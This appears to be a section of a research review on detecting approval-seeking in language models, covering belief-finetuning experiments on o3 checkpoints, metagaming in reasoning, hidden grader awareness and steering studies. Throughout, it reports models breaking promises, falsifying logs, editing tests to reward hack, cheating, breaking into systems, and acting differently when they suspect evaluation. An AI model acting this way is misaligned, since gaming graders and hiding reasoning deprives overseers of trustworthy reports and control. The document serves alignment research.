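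The three models also don't provide an independent check of the method. Højmark and colleagues report having to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A method adjusted on models like these could fail on others.

### Checkpoints from o3's training

The team then applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-only reinforcement learning run in the o3 line, which included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding features and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding tasks.

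Averaged over the tasks, the gaps in favor of the grader over users, leadership and EU law all grew during training. Højmark and colleagues estimate the probability that each of these gaps grew at 1.000 after rounding. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, with probabilities of growth between 0.62 and 0.98. These probabilities account for sampling error in the responses but not for variation between finetuning runs.

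The trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. On short Python problems, all three grader gaps almost certainly grew. On coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

The pairs without the grader help rule out the possibility that the late checkpoint follows documents more closely. They are less helpful for ruling out that the developer came to have less influence on the model. In the simplified model, if users, leadership and EU law all lost the same amount of influence, the gaps between them would stay the same while the gaps in favor of the grader grew. An equal loss seems unlikely, because a fictional EU rule about coding style probably had little influence to lose.

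Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. They gave some copies of the model text saying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while leadership demands honesty, and gave other copies text with the two roles swapped. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

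| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points | Gap, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Reversing the two authorities' preferences multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. The log-odds at the late checkpoint are log(0.87/0.13), or 1.90, and log(0.09/0.91), or −2.31, a difference of 4.2. At the early checkpoint they are −0.41 and −1.15, a difference of 0.75.

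The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often without any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The copies with that belief had also read that leadership demanded honesty, but this made little difference. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises to well below the rate without documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. That effect would cancel out in the difference between the rates for the two sets of documents.

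In a second honesty test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators. Its belief about the grader again had little effect at the early checkpoint and a large effect at the late one. Both honesty tests compared the grader only with leadership, so they lack the control pairs that the coding-style experiment had.

These results are stronger evidence of approval-seeking than a widening gap between two evaluators' scores. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, whereas a habit of finishing tasks by any means would have led it to break the promise under both beliefs.

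### Before and after training to reward hack

The two Redwood Research models that learned to edit their test files are a more independent test, because Højmark and colleagues did not train them. One began as gpt-oss-120b and the other as Kimi K2.5, an open model from another developer. The table shows the grader gap, in percentage points, for list comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Other authority | Before reward-hacking training | After |
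|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Users | 29 | 83 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Average of all three | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Users | 0 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Average of all three | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mention test files, so learning only to edit such files would not explain why a model builds lists differently when a grader's preferences change. The increase therefore suggests that training these models to reward hack also made them more responsive to graders in general.

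The size of the increase in each model also fits Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b responded to the training faster and reasoned more openly about reward than Kimi K2.5. This mildly supports the measure, though with only two models the match could be a coincidence. Kimi K2.5's lower figures are also hard to compare with those for gpt-oss-120b, because the preferences of OpenAI's leadership are less relevant to a model from another company.

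In the other coding tasks, the reward hackers usually had larger grader gaps than the originals. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-breaking task, where some gaps were smaller or negative and the estimates were very uncertain.

### Which preferences the model remembers

The experiment works only if, while doing the task, the model thinks of what it has read. When Højmark and colleagues asked directly, the o3 checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly and the other authorities' preferences at high rates. But the checkpoints seldom mentioned these preferences while coding, especially early in training. On ten of the tasks, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a preference from the documents rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one.

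The growing gap might therefore reflect better recall rather than a stronger wish to please graders. To check this, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly and did not confuse the authorities. The average gap in favor of the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pair. But on each of those ten tasks, the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so this comparison relies on a small and unusual group.

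A more serious difficulty is that the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences but hardly ever what users or leadership wanted or what EU law required. A model that recalls only the grader's preference is not choosing the grader over its developer. Belief transfer also becomes possible again, because the model could take the grader's preference as a sign of what everyone wants. The experimenters could address this by analyzing only responses that recall both the grader's and the developer's preferences.

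In at least one response, the model made this choice knowingly. The late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the tests would decide its grade, and then made a false promise. The researchers selected this transcript, so it can't establish how often this happens.

Højmark and colleagues argue that selective recall may itself result from what a model is trying to do. Each of their three models with known targets recalled its own target's preferences best. In the worst case, the model trained to please leadership correctly stated EU law's preference only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the same EU documents without the competing documents about leadership, it answered correctly every time. In a separate analysis, the model trained to please leadership recalled both preferences in 18% of its answers about EU law and still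 gave leadership's.

Readers of the research have suggested a less worrying explanation. Coding tasks involve tests, so a model trained on text about tests, exams and grading may associate coding with graders more readily than with company leaders. The researchers considered a similar objection and proposed an experiment that sets the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as relevant to coding. They have not yet run it.

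The grader documents might also have taught the model something about quality. One of them claims that graders treat list comprehensions as a sign of expertise and that solutions using them pass 96% of code quality checks. A model that only wanted to write good code could take this as expert advice. That explanation doesn't fit the honesty tests well, because a grader's indifference to a broken promise is no reason to think that breaking it is good work.

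### Side effects, doubts and narrow tasks

These experiments test a finetuned model to draw conclusions about the original, but finetuning can also change the trait being measured. The three models with known target authorities acted on their target's wishes about 70% of the time before finetuning on the documents, and between 37% and 46% of the time afterward. They still followed the target about three times as often as either of the other authorities.

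Højmark and colleagues reply that the documents only state facts about authorities, and that the method detected known differences between models. Any side effect shared by the two copies also cancels out in the gap between them. But a side effect that made a model generally more or less responsive to its beliefs would not cancel out, and they did not compare the models' ordinary behavior before and after finetuning.

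Most results also depend on a single finetuning run for each setting. In an early check with a smaller model, the researchers repeated one setting five times, and the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%. That range is narrow compared with gaps of 30 points or more, but any two of the runs shared more than four fifths of their documents, so the check probably understates how much the results would vary with fresh documents.

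The models might also not believe what they read, since it is implausible that OpenAI's leadership has a strict policy on quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues used AI graders to scan about 80,000 responses for signs of doubt and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. They found only one response in which a model considered that the information might be a red herring, and it came from a reward hacker. The scan could not detect doubts that a model never stated.

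Training might also make a model more skeptical of claims about some authorities than others. After months of automated grading, for example, it might readily accept that graders care about coding style but doubt that company leaders do. The researchers asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings for all four authorities, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, with no sign that it had become more skeptical about the other authorities than about the grader. They consider this weak evidence because how realistic a model finds a document may not determine what it learns from training on it.

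Critics have asked whether the method works only because developers do not yet use it during training. If developers did, models might learn to distrust what they read in training, just as they already distrust some prompts. The researchers are unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The experiment also left out some authorities that might matter, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, which could influence a model more than either OpenAI's leadership or the graders.

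No independent replication of the o3 results seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Outside researchers don't have the intermediate checkpoints, so they would need OpenAI's help to repeat the o3 experiments. They could repeat the work on gpt-oss-120b more easily, because its weights are open and the synthetic documents are public.

### Approval as an end or as a means

A model would follow the grader's preferences whether it wanted approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, so a large grader gap does not mean the model is scheming.

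An experimenter could separate these motives by varying what the model believes about the consequences of the grader's scores. One copy of the model would learn that the scores decide whether developers retrain it, and another would learn that nobody uses them, while the grader's preferences stay the same. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should try to please the grader in both cases, whereas one that uses approval to protect itself should stop when the scores have no consequences. The experiment would need documents that change only this belief, and a model might not believe that anyone would run a grader and ignore its scores.

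The honest tests proposed by Mallen and Shlegeris, which offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, are also meant to separate these motives. But the offer is made openly, so a model that suspects every test has a hidden purpose might refuse regardless of its motives.

### What each kind of test detects

A held-out score and a belief experiment often lead to different conclusions about the same model. In the table, we assume that the held-out evaluator is better than the one used in training and that the model remembers and believes the documents.

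| Case | Change in held-out score compared with training score | Response to a changed belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes long answers out of habit, and these fool the training evaluator | A gap appears | Little or no response |
| The model lacks the ability to improve further | A gap may appear | Little or no response |
| The model seeks approval from a flawed evaluator | A gap usually appears | The model follows the new preference |
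| The model seeks approval from an accurate evaluator | No gap | The model follows the new preference |
| Both evaluators make the same mistakes, and the model exploits them out of habit | No gap | Little or no response |
| The model exploits a small group of users | The average hardly changes | Little or no response, unless the documents describe those users |

Changing what a model believes about its evaluator is most useful when the evaluator is accurate. An approval-seeking model's training and held-out scores then rise together, so more scoring won't reveal its motive. Changing its beliefs might. The experiment also needs no gold evaluator if it measures something a program can count, such as quotation marks, so mistakes shared by the training and gold evaluators can't hide the result.

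The belief experiment does not measure the quality of a model's answers. A model that ignored its grader would have a grader gap of zero even if its answers were false and harmful. A large grader gap on coding style also would not show that the model had exploited anything in training. Establishing how much harm a flawed evaluator has done requires a better judge of the responses themselves.

The two tests also fail to find problems for different reasons. A held-out score can look good because the evaluators share a blind spot or because the reviewer never sees the harmful conversations. A belief experiment can find no effect because the model did not recall the documents or did not believe them. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that on a new model they could not easily tell an absence of reward-seeking from a badly prepared experiment. Asking the model what the grader wants is a useful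 first check, but the o3 checkpoints could answer that question and still left the information out of their reasoning on most tasks.

Held-out scores are much easier to collect than results from the belief experiment. A developer can apply a new judge to responses saved from an old training run, and an outside reviewer can score those responses without access to the model's weights. The belief experiment requires finetuning at least two copies of the model, and the full comparison for o3 required 144 copies.

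## Reasoning about graders observed in frontier training runs

One way to look for approval-seeking is to read what a model writes while it works. This is much easier than changing the model's beliefs, and it leaves the model and the task unchanged. Most recent models reason in writing before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions graders, hidden tests or rewards that are not in the prompt.

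### Metagaming during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked metagaming through part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and it may be wrong about what earns reward.

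Metagaming is evidence that a model represents an evaluator, but not that it acts to please that evaluator.

An AI monitor read the model's reasoning and marked the samples that contained metagaming. Metagaming increased both on scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or underperform and on hard engineering tasks. The share of samples in which the model explicitly said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the tempting scenarios, although this training included no such scenarios. That share stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the model had not started calling everything an alignment test.

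Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention a grader, which explains at most part of the increase in metagaming. In a scenario that pressures the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

The researchers also varied the incentive in one scenario. When they told the model that scoring above a threshold on a quiz would block its deployment, its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when they said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. If this reasoning were just a verbal habit, it would probably have increased in both versions.

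Some of the reasoning was hard to recognize because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers discovered this only by reading many transcripts. The model also began to search its working environment for a grader more often. The researchers add, in notes to the version that OpenAI published, that the model became no better at telling real transcripts from test transcripts when asked. It may therefore have become more inclined to think about evaluation without becoming better at detecting it.

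Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this period, so a held-out evaluator might have found hardly any gap between its scores and the training grader's. In one scenario, where the model reports its ambitions to a safety board, the rate of harmful actions fluctuated but ended near where it started.

### What alignment training changed

OpenAI later gave o3 alignment training and released it. The table compares the last checkpoint from the capabilities run with the released model.

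| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Quiz on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give two possible explanations for the apparent success in the log scenario. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. They were still working on a way to distinguish these.

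The second possibility is plausible because alignment training also has a grader. A model that already reasons about what its environment rewards can score well in alignment training by changing its guess about what is rewarded from "finish the task" to "be honest", which may be easier than acquiring a new motive. Penalizing this reasoning when it is written out could teach the model to hide it.

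Reviewers also confirmed metagaming in ordinary use, in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These counts include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### Written and unwritten awareness in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's pre-release tests, describes similar reasoning early in training. In one task, a snapshot of the model had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. The prompt never mentioned grading, though the bare computer and unusually detailed instructions were hints. The model still listed four things that "the grader" would probably check.

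The user had also asked for those four things, so a model that wanted only to help would have written the same post. In a more telling transcript, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model speculated that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and considered how to satisfy the grader, but did not ask what the user meant.

Anthropic finds these cases concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear cases of such overt reasoning in the final model, and misleading claims about finished work had become rarer. However, a review of 780 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests found one in which a version without harmlessness training favored the easier to check of two conflicting requirements, reasoning that a grader probably couldn't verify the other.

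Anthropic also looked for reasoning about graders that did not appear in the model's output. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activations into short descriptions. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and used a Claude-based classifier to search for reasoning about a grader. They found such reasoning in about 5% of episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier labeled the awareness "exploitative", meaning aimed at gaming the grader, in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading.

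The 5% could be too low or too high. If the model thinks about a grader at a share *f* of its tokens, the chance of catching it at least once in 50 independent draws is

1 − (1 − *f*)⁵⁰.

With *f* at 1%, the method would miss about 60% of the episodes in which the model thought about graders. The same formula applies to false positives. If one flagged token is enough to mark an episode, and the tool and classifier wrongly flag one token in a thousand, they will mark about 5% of episodes even if the model never thinks about graders. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness was not an artifact of the tool, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

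Digital Applied (2026) summarizes Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, a later model, in coding environments where gaming the grader was a high risk. About 24% of training episodes in these environments showed hidden awareness of grading, and 6% showed exploitative awareness. These figures do not establish an increase over Opus 4.8, because its 5% figure covers training as a whole.

According to the same summary, this awareness affected how Fable 5 presented its work, for example through hedging and displays of transparency, but not the code itself. If so, held-out tests of the code would show no gap even if the model were writing its messages for a grader, though a held-out reader of those messages might find one.

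### Cheating and curiosity about the scorer

In June 2026, METR, an organization that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, did not consider its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust because the model cheated so often. Like a gap between the training grader's scores and the gold evaluator's, the cheating does not show what the model was aiming at.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the agents' reasoning and reported in August that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than to steal an answer key. This incident comes closer to revealing an aim than the earlier evidence, because the agents went to considerable effort to act on their questions about an evaluator. But a test of hacking skill gives agents unusual means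 and encouragement to break into systems, so the incident is weak evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

### Steering a model toward automated grading

None of these transcripts reveals whether the thought of a grader changed what the model did. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* tests this by altering the internal state of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and calculated

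*v* = average of (activations when expecting a script − activations when expecting a human).

They then gave the model other tests and added a multiple of *v* to its activations at every token. A positive multiple pushes the model toward its state when it expects a script, and a negative one toward its state when it expects a person.

| Test | Steered toward a script | Steered toward a human |
|---|---|---|
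| Scenarios in which the model can let someone die or leak secrets | More harm | Less harm |
| Scenario in which the model can blackmail someone | Slightly less harm | No clear effect |
| Text adventure games | More killing and power-seeking, less deception | Less killing and power-seeking, more deception |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | More answers the model knew to be false | Fewer such answers, with moderate steering |
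| Chess against a much stronger engine | More thought about cheating, but no more cheating | More fair play |
| Flattery (less certain) | The same or less | More |

An approval-seeking model might produce some of these results. It might flatter a person more than a grading script, and in one transcript, the model gives a misconception because it expects a trivia test's answer key to contain it. But it is hard to see why a script would reward letting someone die. The researchers therefore suspect a broader change of persona, in which the model treats the situation as a game to exploit.

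The prompts also varied both the type of grader and the standard for grading, since a script checks for one correct answer while people may judge overall quality. A reader separated the two in the discussion of the work. With weak steering, the rate of lethal actions stayed at 72% in both directions for the machine-or-human part, but moved between 56% and 78% for the correctness-or-quality part. For reward hacking, the machine-or-human part had the larger effect. With stronger steering, even a random vector moved the leaking rate between 94% and 48%, so the large effects in those scenarios may have little to do with grading.

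One of the researchers thinks it most likely that different contexts trigger different learned habits, and that the model was not thinking about a grader at all. The experiment can't rule this out because, unlike the belief experiments on o3, it changes which evaluator the model expects but not what that evaluator rewards.

### How much to read into a transcript

Critics of the metagaming study object to its definition of metagaming, because whether grading lies outside a scenario's story depends on what the prompt's writer had in mind, and the model sees only the prompt. Suppose Alice and Bob send a model the same coding task. Alice regards it as a job, so she counts any thought about grading as metagaming. Bob regards it as an exam and expects the model to consider what a good answer must contain. The model has to guess whether the task is a job or an exam, and Alice would count that guess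 as metagaming too.

In one published transcript, the late o3 checkpoint had to say whether a quoted question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and it reasoned at length about where the question had come from. A careful person might do the same, because the question asks about the developers' purposes. One of the study's authors replied that this example was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and that others are clearer. In the transcript about the safety board, for instance, the model explicitly writes that it must maximize its "final reward".

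The two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found no sign of a malicious persona. They study metagaming because a model would need it to get around monitoring or training. Their most prominent critic accepts that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, but he argues that most of the irritating behavior in everyday use is reflexive, such as a stylistic tic that persists after the user has made clear they don't want it.

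Even a clear transcript can be consistent with several motives. An approval-seeking model will think about the grader, but a helpful model may do the same to work out what counts as a good job. A model may also have picked up phrases about graders because they tended to precede rewarded answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede that they could not tell from o3's reasoning why it took misaligned actions, and that terminal and instrumental motives may be hard to separate.

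If a held-out reader rejects more and more summaries that the training judge accepts, the scores alone don't show why, but transcripts can help. A transcript in which the model predicts what the judge will overlook suggests a cause that researchers can test. For example, they could rerun the task while preventing the model from writing about graders, and see whether the summaries improve. If the summaries don't improve, the sentences about graders may have had no effect, or the model may have had the same thoughts without writing them.

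The rates also cannot be checked against ground truth, as they could be with a model organism. If a monitor flags metagaming in 20% of samples, people can check whether it classified the text correctly, but they do not know in how many samples the model was actually acting for a grader.

### When a model suspects a hidden check

In theory, a model can seek approval without producing a gap if it anticipates a second reviewer. The o3 transcripts contain guesses about such a reviewer. In the safety-board scenario, the model reasoned that it could lie because nobody could check its answers, but then reasoned that a "hidden evaluation" might compare them with its private answers. On the impossible coding task, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

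Suppose a model gives acceptable answers at a rate *w* when it suspects a further check and *u* when it doesn't. If it suspects one in a share *s* of test prompts and a share *t* of ordinary prompts, then

acceptable answers in the test − acceptable answers in ordinary use = (*s* − *t*)(*w* − *u*).

With invented values of 60% for *s*, 10% for *t*, 90% for *w* and 60% for *u*, the held-out evaluator accepts 78% of the answers in the test but would accept only 63% in ordinary use. If the training evaluator can't distinguish the two kinds of answer, and the model had no such suspicions when training began, the gap is 15 points smaller in the test than in ordinary use.

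Some evidence suggests that both factors matter. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could distinguish real deployment data from synthetic recreations 79% of the time, up from 68% for its predecessor. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In the scenarios where its behavior changed most, the model often noticed a problem while reasoning but left it out of its answer or went ahead anyway. Anthropic tentatively concludes that the model is modestly more honest and thorough when it is aware of being evaluated, though the suppression also degraded its output somewhat. A small gap is therefore less reassuring if the model often suspects it is being tested.

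But *w* can also be lower than *u*. If expecting an automated check makes a model treat its task as a game, as the steering study suggests, tests will make it look worse than it is in ordinary use. Some users report that GPT-5.6 Sol rarely cheats in their daily work, despite its record on METR's tasks, while others find that current models often cut corners on long, unsupervised jobs. Developers would need to measure whether suspicion improves or worsens a given model's answers before they could correct the gap.

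Using the held-out evaluator to score responses from ordinary use could avoid part of the problem, because models have less reason to expect a test there. This protection may not last. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehavior they catch in deployment into new evaluations and then improve their models on those, which could favor models that notice when they are being observed.
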